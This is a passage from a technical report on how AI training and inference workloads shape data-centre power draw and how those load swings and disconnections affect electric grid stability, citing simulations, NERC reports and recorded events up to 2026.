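| 20% | 2.38 and 6.08 MW | 2.56 | 0.26 and 0.46 MW | 1.79 |
| 40% | 3.56 and 7.34 MW | 2.06 | 0.39 and 0.80 MW | 2.04 |
| 60% | 4.74 and 7.31 MW | 1.54 | 0.53 and 0.80 MW | 1.52 |
| 80% | 5.91 and 7.32 MW | 1.24 | 0.66 and 0.80 MW | 1.21 |

The paper reports that the ratio of peak to average power is 9% lower for inference than for training, which might mean that inference sites put less strain on the grid. Nearly all of that difference comes from the 20% case, and in the other three cases the ratios for inference and training are almost equal.

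Both sites also had a daily cycle. Inference requests rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., with less traffic at weekends. At the training site, job submissions rose after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m. At 80% utilization, the cycle weakened at both sites. Training jobs waited an average of 6.5 hours in the queue, which kept the servers busy overnight, while the inference site left about 15% of its requests unanswered.

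This simulation is weak evidence for how a site that trains one large model behaves. Its biggest job used 16 of 2,840 servers, so hundreds of unrelated jobs could run at once, and its one-minute steps would have hidden a one-second swing anyway. It is better evidence for a shared facility with many small customers.

### How much power goes unused

Operators also compare the two workloads by their headroom, the gap between the power that equipment is rated for and the most it draws. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), by Patel, Choukse and colleagues, published the best-known figures, which come from Microsoft's Azure cloud. It also introduced POLCA, a system for fitting more servers within a fixed power budget. According to Vercellino and colleagues, Azure's headroom was about 3% for training and 21% for inference. Individual inference servers also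 had high peaks, but at different times, so POLCA could add about 30% more inference servers and rarely had to slow servers down.

Later work mostly repeats this contrast or simulates it. *Lit Silicon* (2025), a paper on how heat affects groups of GPUs, says that inference leaves abundant spare power and training much less, but it gives no new fleet figures. In the simulated Azure day of Wilkins and colleagues, the site's power draw peaked at 0.75 MW, 37% below its 1.19 MW rating. They also estimated that a row with a 600 kW supply could hold 57 racks, compared with 23 if planned by rated power.

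The laboratory's simulation shows the opposite, with more headroom at the training site (27%) than at the inference site (20%). Its small training jobs never kept their chips near TDP, while its inference servers often ran close to saturation. Headroom therefore depends on job size and server load as well as on whether the work is training or inference. There seems to be no newer public comparison based on metered power from a working fleet, so the 3% and 21% are best treated as figures for Azure in 2023 and 2024.

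### The two curves at four time scales

The 100,000-chip training site from the previous section draws 100 MW while computing. Suppose the same chips instead serve users from 12,500 independent servers and draw 60 MW on average. If each server's power varies as much as in the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, chance alone makes the total fluctuate by about 0.3 MW. Scaling their daily cycle up to this site gives a peak of about 71 MW and a fastest change of about 10 MW in 15 minutes.

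| Time scale | Training one large model | Serving many users |
|---|---|---|
| About a second or less | Regular swing of 30 to 90 MW | Irregular fluctuation of about 0.3 MW |
| Minutes | Level average, with sudden drops for checkpoints and failures | Gradual drift with traffic, up to 10 MW in 15 minutes |
| A day | Nearly flat | Peak of about 71 MW in the afternoon, low at night |
| Months | High for the length of the job, then idle until the next | Weekly cycle, with growth or decline as usage changes |

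Training and inference power fluctuations differ most on timescales of around one second. Even if correlated bursts made the inference fluctuation ten times larger, it would be only a tenth of the smallest training swing in the table. Published inference traces may look slightly steadier than the real load, though. Wang and colleagues recorded most of their serving runs with a smoothed sensor reading, which reduces peaks shorter than a second. Their H100 and H200 GPUs drew steadier power than older chips in serving but less steady power in fine-tuning, so newer hardware may widen the difference between training and inference.

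Over minutes, a sharp fall in power is more typical of training than of inference. Training can take a site down to its idle level, which Mughees and colleagues put at 20–25%. Inference servers in continuous use do not all go idle together unless something fails, but they can ramp up together. Bashir and colleagues give the example of millions of people opening the same assistant at the start of the working day, when operators bring more servers online.

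A training job's power curve is flat over a day because the work does not depend on when people are awake. An inference site with a long queue also has a flat curve. An inference site's power draw need not follow the waking hours of its own region, because operators can send requests to servers elsewhere. The combined power draw of many sites serving different time zones is smoother than that of any one site.

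Over months, the power draw of training looks like a series of blocks. Mughees and colleagues say a large job lasts from several days to several months. Inference sites also tend to be smaller than training sites, at least for now. Bashir and colleagues say inference deployments typically draw 10–30 MW each, compared with hundreds of megawatts or more for a training campus, although a table in the same paper allows for inference sites of hundreds of megawatts.

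### Batch inference and separate prefill servers

Some inference, such as transcribing videos, summarizing documents and producing training data, can run as batch jobs with no user waiting. These jobs keep servers saturated for as long as the work lasts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate data. That much work would keep 10,000 GPUs busy for about 20 days, and the load curve over a day or a week could be as flat as that of a training run.

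Power draw can also be periodic in batch inference. When Wang and colleagues kept 32 requests in progress and made every answer the same length, each group of requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then the next group started. Power rose and fell with a period close to the time one request takes. An answer of 512 tokens at 50 tokens a second takes about ten seconds, which gives a frequency of about 0.1 Hz, not far below the 0.16 Hz estimated for the largest batches in Llama 3 training.

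This rhythm is easily disrupted. The experiment produced it by making the model continue to a fixed length even after its answer was complete. Normal answers end at different times, which soon breaks up the group. Nothing keeps separate servers in step either. If an operator started thousands of them at once on identical work, their total power draw might rise and fall for a few cycles before they drifted out of step.

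Some operators split inference between two groups of servers, one for prefill and one for decode. The decode servers have a fairly steady draw. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that decode power was flat and stayed below the chip's ceiling in tests on models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Prefill servers do the heavy arithmetic, so each should run closer to TDP while it has prompts to process. A hall of prefill servers could reach the same average draw as a training hall, but its servers would still start processing prompts at different moments. A meter at the grid connection would record the combined draw of both groups.

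### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has the same forward pass, backward pass and update as any other training, but it often uses few chips. Sixteen of the laboratory's servers have a combined rating of 56 kW, which is too little to notice at a 100 MW site. When a provider fine-tunes models for hundreds of customers, the jobs are not synchronized, and their total power draw can be as smooth as that of inference.

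The method also affects the step frequency. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which the laboratory used, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The backward pass still carries the error through the whole model but does not compute gradients for the fixed parameters. Going by Wang and colleagues' operation counts, skipping those gradients reduces the work from about six operations per parameter per token to about four. With the same batch, chips and efficiency, the computing part of each step would take about a third less time.

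### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers. During the training of Olmo 3's reasoning models, answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one such answer takes over three minutes, so prefill is a tiny share of the work and each server's number of active requests changes slowly. Long requests also keep more work in progress, which pushes the GPU towards its limit. A busy server's power draw should therefore be higher and steadier than with short answers.

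Agents, which call tools and act in several steps, may have the opposite effect. One finished answer can immediately trigger several new requests, each with its own prefill. Wilkins and colleagues expect this to make arrivals less independent and so weaken the averaging across servers. They did not simulate this effect, and its size will depend on whether one agent's requests go to a few servers or many.

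### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training in one job. In the version used for many language models, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. The updated parameters then go back to the chips that generate answers, and the cycle repeats.

The resulting curve depends on which chips do what. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, compare three arrangements on NVIDIA's H100 and GB200 GPUs:

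- The same chips take turns generating and training. The whole job alternates between an inference-like curve and a training-like one.
- Separate groups of chips generate and train, and each waits for the other. One group's draw rises as the other's falls, so the total varies less than either.
- Separate groups work at the same time, with training using answers from a slightly older version of the model. Both curves are present together.

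When the chips alternate between generation and training, short answers finish first and leave much of the hardware with little to do while the long ones are completed. Power should therefore fall towards the end of generation and rise when training begins. The period of this cycle varies because answer lengths change as the model learns. The usual rhythm of training steps appears only during the training phase.

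Generation can take up most of the job's time. Morrison and colleagues report that generation for the Olmo 3 models took about eight times as long as the matching training step, even though the two overlapped. The generating GPUs drew an estimated 600 W each, while the training GPUs averaged only 130–220 W because they were waiting for answers about 75% of the time.

Suppose a job has 800 chips generating at a constant 600 W and 200 training. If the training chips draw 650 W for 25 seconds and 75 W for the next 75, the job's total draw alternates between 610 and 495 kW in a cycle that repeats every 100 seconds. The fast swing from the training steps is present for only a quarter of the time and comes from only a fifth of the chips, so a search for the steady rhythm of the two-phase training model could miss it.

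Updating the parameters may also produce a distinct pattern in the power trace. In one scheme that Sharma and colleagues tested, the generating chips pause mid-answer, load the new parameters, recompute their KV caches and resume generating. Recomputing a cache is the same kind of work as prefill, so power draw should dip briefly and then rise in a burst on all the generating chips at once.

Power management also changes the power trace. By default, the GPUs ran near their maximum clock speed even while waiting, which wastes power. Choosing lower clock speeds for each phase cut the energy per training token by up to 28%, usually slowing training by less than 2%. The savings were largest when separate groups of GPUs waited for each other, where the controller also dropped waiting chips to a very low clock speed. This lowers the troughs in each group's power curve as well as the peaks, so a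 job that uses less energy does not necessarily have smaller power swings.

Reinforcement learning took 17% of the computing used to develop Olmo 3, not counting data generation on Frontier. For the larger reasoning model, generating answers used 87% of the energy spent on the training stages specific to that model. Morrison and colleagues describe this work as functionally identical to large-scale inference.

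## Checking whether a power swing can harm the grid

An inference site's load mostly changes slowly enough for power stations to follow, so synchronized training is the main concern for grid oscillations. To judge a training site, an engineer works out the size of its load swings in megawatts, their frequencies, and how fast the load ramps, then compares each figure with what the local grid tolerates. The comparison is the hardest part, because the same swing can be harmless at one connection point and dangerous at another.

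The 100,000-chip site has a 30 MW swing once a second, with a ramp rate of 300 MW per second. This swing contains smooth waves of 15.5 MW at 1 Hz, 9.1 MW at 2 Hz and 2 MW at 3 Hz. The list of swings to check should also include those from start-ups, checkpoints and crashes.

Published swing sizes are easy to misread by a factor of two. Grid operators usually give the full distance between the lowest and highest points ("peak to peak"), while a wave's amplitude is the distance from its average to its peak. The wave with an amplitude of 15.5 MW is therefore 31 MW peak to peak. This section gives swings peak to peak.

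### What resonates at each frequency

The large generators on a grid have heavy rotors that turn in step, and the lines between the generators act a little like springs. After a disturbance, the rotors swing slightly ahead of and behind one another before settling. Each pattern of swinging is called a mode and has its own natural frequency. A load whose power draw rises and falls at that frequency adds energy on every cycle, so the swinging builds up, which is called resonance. Choukse and colleagues describe three frequency ranges in which it can occur.

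In inter-area oscillations, which occur below 1 Hz, whole regions of a grid swing against each other through the long lines that connect them. In one mode of the grid that covers eastern North America, generators in the Northeast speed up while those in the South slow down, and then the pattern reverses.

Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, generators in the same power plant or in neighbouring plants swing against each other.

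The shafts of individual turbines twist at frequencies from about 7 Hz to above 100 Hz. A large steam turbine has several sections and a generator on one long shaft, and the sections can rotate slightly against each other. Prolonged twisting fatigues the metal and can break the shaft.

The strain a fluctuating load puts on a generator's shaft depends strongly on how fast the load fluctuates. ESIG's *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations*, a slide deck from an association of grid engineers, reports a simulation of this by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT. The simulated load jumped between 25 and 100 MW next to a 100 MW generator whose shaft twists most easily at 12 Hz. When the load jumped at 2 Hz, the torque on the shaft varied by 0.23 times its rated value. At 12 Hz, the torque varied by 5.1 times its rated value, but the generator's electrical output swung by only 12 MW instead of 33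 MW, so the second case would have looked safer to an engineer watching only the output.

Training steps usually repeat at frequencies in the two lower ranges. The faster cycles within a step, which Krajacic and colleagues put at 5 to 30 Hz, can reach the shaft range.

### Damping and amplification

Friction, electrical resistance and the generators' control systems take energy out of an oscillation. The damping ratio, written ζ, measures how quickly. At a ratio of 5%, a free oscillation loses about 27% of its size in each cycle, and at 1% only about 6%. If the ratio is negative, the oscillation grows by itself. This happened in the western grid on 10 August 1996. After a series of outages, an oscillation grew to about 1,000 MW and the grid broke into four islands.

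The standard formula for a single oscillator gives the effect of a steady push. If the push has frequency f and the mode has natural frequency f₀, the response is larger than the response to an equally strong but very slow push by a factor of

G = 1 / √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²], where r = f / f₀

When the two frequencies match, r is 1, the first term in the root disappears, and

G = 1 / (2ζ)

A push at the natural frequency therefore produces ten times the static response with 5% damping and fifty times with 1% damping. The response is much smaller away from that frequency. At 5% damping, a push 10% below the natural frequency produces 4.8 times the static response, and a push at twice the natural frequency produces 0.33 times.

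Resonance also takes time to develop. At 5% damping, the oscillation needs nine or ten cycles to reach 95% of its full size, which is about 38 seconds for a mode at 0.25 Hz. A single checkpoint is too brief for the oscillation to build up this far, but a training job can repeat its step for weeks.

NERC's *Interconnection Oscillation Analysis* (2019) measured the main inter-area modes of the three large North American grids from recordings of disturbances. The values in the last column come from applying the formula to the report's averages.

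| Grid | Mode frequency | Average damping ratio | Amplification at resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.16–0.22 Hz | 9.7% | 5.2 |
| Eastern | 0.23–0.24 Hz | 12.8% | 3.9 |
| Eastern | 0.29–0.32 Hz | 16.5% | 3.0 |
| Texas | 0.62–0.73 Hz | 9.3% | 5.4 |
| Western | 0.24–0.27 Hz | 13.5% | 3.7 |
| Western | 0.37–0.42 Hz | 12.7% | 3.9 |

The power draw of large training jobs can swing at these frequencies. Before allowing for communication time, the step frequencies estimated earlier for Llama 3 were about 0.65, 0.33 and 0.16 Hz at its three batch sizes. The first is inside the Texas range, the second is just above a range in the Eastern grid, and the third is at the bottom edge of another Eastern range. Enlarging the batch partway through a job can move the frequency of its power swings onto a grid mode, even if no chips are added.

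Damping depends on which lines and generators are in service, so it can fall below the reassuring averages in the table. It may also be declining. Mughees and colleagues say that replacing conventional generators with solar, wind and batteries generally reduces the damping of inter-area modes. They also say that modes once near 0.5–0.8 Hz are moving towards 0.1–0.3 Hz, where slow training cycles have more of their energy.

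Damping figures need some care, because Choukse and colleagues write as if real grids had damping ratios above one. A system with a ratio of one or more returns to rest after a disturbance without oscillating. NERC calls a ratio above 0.1 well damped.

A grid also has many modes, and a load affects some more than others depending on its location. NERC therefore looks for three conditions: the power swing's frequency is close to a mode's frequency, the mode is poorly damped, and the source of the swing is at a location that participates strongly in that mode. It expects strong resonance when all three hold, moderate resonance with two and mild resonance with one.

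### A yardstick: Florida, January 2019

The best-known recent example of a forced oscillation occurred on 11 January 2019 at a Florida power plant. A bad connection in a voltage sensor gave false readings to the controls of a steam turbine, which began shutting and reopening the steam valves about every four seconds. According to NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), the turbine's output swung by about 200 MW at 0.25 Hz for 18 minutes, and power flows as far away as New England swung by about 50 MW.

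Two of the three conditions for resonance were present. The frequency matched a mode of the Eastern grid, and Florida is a sensitive location for that mode. But the mode was well damped, at 12.9%, which limits the amplification to a factor of about 3.9. If the damping had been 5%, the same turbine would have caused an oscillation about 2.6 times as large, or roughly 130 MW in New England.

The grid did not break up, and Choukse and colleagues say the event caused no serious disruption. But during the 18-minute event, grid operators had to phone one another one at a time because their shared hotline was out of order, and several were considering shutting down large generators for safety. They confirmed the source only hours after the plant's staff had switched the turbine off. NERC could not explain why the voltage swing on one 230 kV line connection grew from about 4 to 8 kV while the turbine's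 own swing stayed constant.

A training site whose power draw drops by 30% would need about 670 MW of chips to produce a 200 MW swing. If the chips fell almost to idle, about 220 MW would be enough. The largest campuses exceed both figures, but to repeat the Florida case, one job would have to occupy most of the site and take about four seconds per step.

Even a small power swing can harm the grid if it occurs in the wrong place, so the size of a swing alone is a poor guide to its effect. In November 2005, a faulty valve at a plant in Alberta caused a 20 MW oscillation at 0.27 Hz, close to a natural frequency of the western grid. The flow on the lines between Oregon and California then swung by 200 MW. By contrast, a 200 MW oscillation at a Mississippi nuclear plant in 2016 produced swings of 40 MW on a line between New York and New England.

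### What a utility specifies

Few data-centre developers have a model of the grid they are joining, so they design to limits set by the utility. Choukse and colleagues describe the usual parts of such a specification, some of which apply to the trace itself and others to its power spectrum.

| Part | What it limits | The 100,000-chip site with a 30% drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up and ramp-down rates | Megawatts per second in each direction | 300 MW per second |
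| Dynamic power range | How far the load may move quickly before the ramp limits apply | 30 MW |
| Cap within a critical band, such as 0.1–20 Hz | Variation at frequencies that could cause resonance, for example 20% of the total | About 98% of the total |

The dynamic range matters most for ordinary training steps. With a permitted range of 10 MW, the site would have to remove two-thirds of its swing, whatever its ramp rate. The ramp limits matter more for start-ups and crashes, because power stations need time to follow a large change. The New York State Reliability Council's *Reliability Risks Summary* (2026) warns that existing plants may be unable to follow fast ramps.

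A cap that is only a percentage doesn't account for the size of the power swing. Almost all the variation of a regular one-second cycle is between 0.1 and 20 Hz, so a 1 MW load with that cycle fails the test just as a 1,000 MW load does. A large load could even pass by adding variation outside the band. Engineers also need a limit in megawatts at each frequency.

The alternative is to limit the total change in power, regardless of frequency. ESIG cites ATC, a Midwestern transmission company, which allows less than 25 MW of variation in any five seconds unless a study justifies an exception. The 30 MW swing exceeds that limit. ESIG says that a single limit is simple to understand and covers several risks at once, but that it is hard to choose one that protects equipment without restricting harmless loads. Limits that vary by frequency can be matched to the weak points of particular machines,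 but they are harder to measure and enforce.

### Voltage flicker

A power swing can be a nuisance even if it doesn't make anything resonate. The voltage nearby drops slightly when a site draws more current and recovers when it draws less, which may make lamps on the same network visibly flicker. People notice flicker most at around 9 Hz, so a one-second training cycle has to move the voltage further than a swing near 9 Hz to be as noticeable.

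The change in voltage depends on the grid's strength at that point, which engineers express as short-circuit capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA). Dividing the power swing by this capacity gives a rough upper limit on the change. For a 30 MW swing, the limit is 1.5% at a fairly weak point of 2,000 MVA and 0.3% at a strong one of 10,000 MVA. The actual change is usually smaller because high-voltage lines have little resistance.

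ESIG says an ordinary power-flow calculation is enough to estimate worst-case flicker, but a simulated flicker meter is more precise. Flicker can also be the first sign of an underlying problem. Mughees and colleagues report that an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz from a Virginia data-centre campus was first noticed as visible flicker near three substations.

### What the simulations found

Researchers can't swing the load on a real grid until it fails, so most evidence about large AI loads comes from computer models. Three studies of different grids found different kinds of danger.

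Ko and Zhu applied the two-phase load model described earlier to simplified models of the western and northeastern grids. The western model had 60.8 GW of load, including seven 1 GW data centres that made up 11.5% of the total. A fifth of each data centre's load was fluctuating AI work. The grid's frequency, which should stay close to 60 Hz, swung by up to about 0.2 Hz. When they halved the generators' inertia, the resistance of their heavy rotors to changes in speed, the swing exceeded 0.4 Hz. In the northeastern model, which had three data centres, the swing was about 0.1 Hz.

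In these runs, the size of the oscillation depended mainly on whether the load swung at the same frequency as one of the grid's modes. Replacing seven generators with renewable sources cut the inertia even further, but the oscillation was smaller than in the original case because the change removed a mode near 1 Hz. Concentrating the same total load in three sites made the oscillation larger, as did spreading sites across the grid, where they could excite more modes. But in one run with the sites close together, the local voltage fell so low that the simulation stopped.

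These numbers probably overstate the danger to a real grid. Both models had unstable modes before any data centre began to fluctuate, including one at 1.06 Hz in the western model. An unstable mode grows after the slightest disturbance, so some of the oscillation came from the models themselves. In the real western grid, NERC measured main modes at 0.24 to 0.42 Hz, with damping of about 13%. Ko and Zhu found that the grid frequency followed the load closely near 1 Hz but only weakly at lower frequencies, so the 1 Hz oscillation was mainly due to the data centres, while much of the slower movement came from the grid model.

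Krajacic and colleagues started from stable grids, which makes their results easier to interpret. In the smallest grid, a 150 MW data centre shared a connection point with 1,350 MW of other load. When the short-circuit capacity was 2,000 MVA or more, the voltage oscillated but stayed within bounds for swings of up to 160 MW. At 1,000 MVA, the voltage collapsed at a swing of 160 MW but not at 140 MW.

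The mode had a damping ratio of 24.5%, for which the oscillator formula gives an amplification of only two. The formula did not predict the collapse because it assumes that the grid responds in proportion to the power swing. In a weak grid, a large swing can take the voltage to a point where the network can no longer supply the load. Beyond that point there is no steady oscillation, so the formula does not apply.

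With the generator's own damping cut to a tenth, the limit fell to about 82 MW. Lowering the load's frequency by 10% raised the limit to 149 MW, and increasing the frequency by 10% raised it to 273 MW. A small change in step time can therefore help as much as a large reduction in the swing.

A second test grid had two areas and a poorly damped mode at 0.62 Hz. As the swing increased from 50 to 150 MW, the frequency that caused the largest response fell from 0.62 to 0.57 Hz, so a job tuned to avoid the mode at low power might excite it at high power. Loads cycling at 0.20 and 0.12 Hz also excited the mode, because their third and fifth harmonics, respectively (the waves at three and five times the main frequency), were close to its frequency. A job with five-second steps can therefore disturb a mode that repeats every 1.7 seconds.

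In the third grid, which had five areas, the effect of a power swing depended heavily on location. The largest swing the grid could tolerate was 124, 322 and 434 MW at three connection points within one area. When two sites in that area swung together, the oscillation nearly doubled. Moving the second site to one distant area reduced the total oscillation because its effect arrived almost half a cycle late, but from another area it increased the total.

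In *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads*, Kwon, Mukherjee and Adetola (2025) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a far heavier data-centre load. Three data centres took 35–37% of the total load on a standard 68-bus test grid. With one set of load profiles, which included a persistent oscillation of nearly 20% at one site, the grid stayed up but its frequency fluctuated constantly. When the researchers made all the load fluctuations 1.6 times larger, the frequency collapsed after 12 seconds.

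They also found that a data centre can alter the damping simply by drawing power. In one layout, raising its load from 25% below nominal to 15% above cut the damping of a 0.40 Hz mode from about 1.15% to below 0.5%. By the formula, that raises the amplification from 43 to more than 100. In another layout, the same increase raised the damping of a 0.64 Hz mode from 1.5% to nearly 16% but made a different mode unstable. An interconnection study that checks only the best-known mode could miss that instability.

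The collapse is weak evidence about today's grids. Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, although their share is much higher in some regions. The test grid also began with far less damping than NERC measured. The load profiles came from a university computing cluster, and scaling up a small cluster's trace leaves out the averaging across many jobs that would occur at a large site.

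### How far square waves mislead

Most of these studies use a square or near-square wave because few operators publish real traces. A square wave is usually a harsher test than a training job because it repeats exactly and jumps instantly, which puts too much energy into the high frequencies. Krajacic and colleagues found that equal time at high and low power produces the largest oscillation, whereas training jobs usually spend more time at high power.

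Irregular steps weaken the resonance most in lightly damped modes, but the amplification that remains in those modes is still large. Ko and Zhu's 10% variation in step length reduces the typical amplification from 50 to about 25 for a mode with 1% damping, and from 10 to about 8 for one with 5%.

For turbine shafts, the shape of the wave makes a bigger difference. In the ERCOT simulation, a load profile that imitated measured AI training moved the shaft torque by 0.04 times its rated value. That is less than a fifth of the figure for the two-cycle square wave, although the load swung slightly more in the training profile. Adding a 12 Hz ripple to the same profile raised the torque to 0.99. Smoothing a recorded trace before using it, as is often done in studies of slow oscillations, may remove this ripple.

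A square wave can also miss a resonance by chance. If it spends equal time at each level, it has no even harmonics, so a 2 Hz wave has no component at the shaft's natural frequency of 12 Hz, which is its sixth harmonic. At 2.4 Hz, the fifth harmonic would have matched that frequency and produced a torque of about 1.0 times the rated value instead of 0.23. A real training cycle has phases of unequal length and therefore has even harmonics too.

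A study can also understate the risk to the grid by assuming too small a swing. Ko and Zhu let only a fifth of each site's load fluctuate and call this conservative, but the load of a campus dedicated to one training job would swing by several times as much. Single-site studies also omit the chance that the power swings of several nearby jobs become synchronized. *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* (2026) treats the uncertain frequency and timing of each source as essential to a grid-wide analysis.

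An engineer who has only a square wave can reduce these errors by sweeping its frequency through each mode's frequency and through a half, a third and a fifth of that frequency. Repeating the sweep with the wave at high power for different shares of each cycle also helps.

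## What grid reliability bodies have recorded and now require

The simulations concern power swings that a workload imposes on the grid. The largest disturbances on record instead began with a fault on the grid, which lowered the voltage and led data centres to disconnect themselves. The two problems need different remedies, though reports often treat them as one. Smoothing a training job's power draw does not keep a data centre connected through a voltage dip, and an inference site can disconnect as easily as a training site.

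ESIG's report *Large Load Disturbance Events*, released in March 2026, treats ride-through failures and load-driven oscillations separately. A ride-through failure occurs when a large load disconnects from the grid during a disturbance. In a load-driven oscillation, the facility itself makes power on the grid swing. Both AI training and backup power equipment can cause such oscillations, so an oscillation near a data centre does not prove that anyone is training a model there.

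### Disconnections after a voltage dip

A short circuit on a transmission line pulls down the voltage over a wide area until breakers cut the line off, usually within a tenth of a second. A data centre's UPS detects the dip and switches the computers to batteries, and backup generators may then take over. The computers keep running but stop drawing power from the grid. Power stations are suddenly producing more than the grid needs, so frequency and voltage rise.

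When a data center's computing load moves to backup power, the meter at the grid connection can show what looks like a crashed training job, even though the chips may never have paused. A voltage dip just before the load falls suggests a move to backup power. So does a load below the site's idle level, since cooling may also move to backup power.

The table combines events reported by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, with a list that ERCOT (2025) compiled in May 2025.

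| Date | Place | Load lost | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | Virginia | About 1,500 MW | Fault on the transmission grid |
| 17 February 2025 | Virginia | About 1,500 MW | Sudden move to backup power |
| 22 July 2026 | Virginia | About 3,800 MW | Broken 230 kV line |
| By May 2025 | Texas | About 1,500 MW in one event | Several separate trips of cryptocurrency mines |
| By May 2025 | Ireland | Up to 321 MW | Three events |
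| By May 2025 | Territory of the US utility AEP | Sites of 68 and 80 MW | Two faults |

The July 2024 loss was large because many sites reacted to the same fault in the same way. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate data-centre loads at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 MW. A cap on the size of individual sites would therefore not have prevented the loss.

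Texas has had similar trouble with cryptocurrency mines. Gravois (2024), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events*, reviewed the state's events up to 2023. Every load involved that had gone through ERCOT's connection process for large loads was, as far as ERCOT knew, a mine. ERCOT also found that similar voltage dips made sites shed very different shares of their load, which suggests that equipment and settings matter as much as the depth of the dip. At a NERC conference (NERC, 2026), ERCOT listed three other events, between March 2023 and November 2025, that involved industrial loads with variable-speed motor drives rather than computers.

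The loss of 22 July 2026 is the best documented. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. At 07:56:09 a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Breakers disconnected the line within two or three cycles of the grid's 60 Hz current (at most 50 milliseconds).

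Automatic equipment then tried several times to reconnect the line, as it normally does, because many faults, such as those from lightning, disappear by themselves. This fault persisted, so each attempt made the voltage dip again. Data centres moved to backup power during these attempts, and at 07:56:33 Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 MW.

The loss of so much load raised the voltage, which PJM says caused more data centres to disconnect from the grid. Dominion logged this second loss, of 1,099 MW, at 07:57:40. Two more failed attempts to reconnect the line, 10 and 15 seconds earlier, may have contributed.

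Load in Dominion's area fell by 22%, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW. PJM's operators reduced generators' output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

Dominion's and PJM's records do not quite agree. Dominion's two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW. PJM's load had also reached its low level by 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion logged the second loss. These discrepancies support ESIG's call for high-resolution meters at each facility.

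The frequency of the Eastern grid peaked at 60.047 Hz in the 2024 event and 60.092 Hz in the 2026 event. Generator owners there must generally set their protection so that generators stay connected below 60.5 Hz, according to NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), so even the 2026 peak was less than a fifth of the way from 60 Hz to that limit. The second wave of losses is more worrying, because if one group of data centres disconnects and raises the voltage enough to disconnect another, a modest fault can lead to a much larger loss of load.

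PJM blames the data centres' settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said that the fault was ordinary and correctly cleared, and that the sites disconnect too early. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* reports that NERC reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 event, finding that customers' protection equipment, not the utility's, shed all of the load. ESIG compares these disconnections with the North American blackout of 2003, when generators' protection settings made sense for each plant but together took many plants offline at once.

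### Oscillations near computing loads

Records of oscillations are fewer and less complete. The best-measured case is the 23 Hz swing recorded in October 2024 at the Texas cryptocurrency mine described earlier. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports that the site's telemetry had already shown swings of about 40 MW on 24 July.

NERC attributes the oscillation to an interaction between control systems. Training steps can't have caused it, because a cryptocurrency mine has none. Electronic power supplies constantly adjust the current they draw in response to the voltage, and that current in turn changes the voltage. On a weak grid, this feedback loop can sustain an oscillation even when the computers' work is steady. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, 2026) modelled the incident as such a loop and reproduced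 it in a detailed simulation that closely matched the fault recorder's data.

NERC gives the same explanation for an oscillation at a data centre on Dominion's grid, presumably the 14.7 Hz one mentioned earlier. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the 14.7 Hz oscillation lasted two hours and died away by itself. Operators watched it but could not respond proactively.

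A third case looks more like a swing in the workload. Vanfretti (2026) studied power swings at a substation serving a data centre on Dominion's grid. Engineers noticed the swings after a nearby line went out of service, so the grid at first looked unstable. Longer recordings showed a pattern closer to that of a load that cycles on its own. A short recording made just after a disturbance can therefore suggest the wrong cause.

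Electranix's *Investigation into Vulnerability of Synchronous Machines* (2025), a consultant's presentation for ERCOT, also lists an event on Dominion's grid at 1 to 11 Hz. By January 2026, ERCOT (2026) had added a December 2025 entry to the same list of field cases. It covers the load profile of a large electronic load during normal operation rather than a malfunction.

None of these accounts identifies a training job as the source. This is only weak evidence that training is harmless, since many sites lack the recorders needed to trace a fast oscillation and operators rarely disclose what their chips were doing at the time. But without such an account, the case for limiting training swings relies mainly on simulations and on measured traces like Microsoft's and Meta's, while ride-through rules are supported by recorded disconnections of gigawatts of load.

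### NERC's response

NERC's mandatory standards apply to companies it registers, such as grid operators and the owners of power lines and generators. It has not registered data-centre operators, so it has mostly addressed the companies that connect and supply data centres.

NERC's Large Loads Task Force, which later became a working group, first met in October 2024. In January 2025 NERC published its review of the Virginia loss, and in July the task force published a white paper, *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads*. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites the white paper for the estimate that power swings from AI training range from tens of megawatts to more than 100 MW. The task force defined a large load as one that can put the grid at risk, but gave no minimum size, which is adequate for a survey of risks but too vague for an enforceable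 rule.

NERC also issued a Level 2 alert in 2025, which recommended ways to study, connect and operate large loads. From the replies, NERC concluded that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with computing loads.

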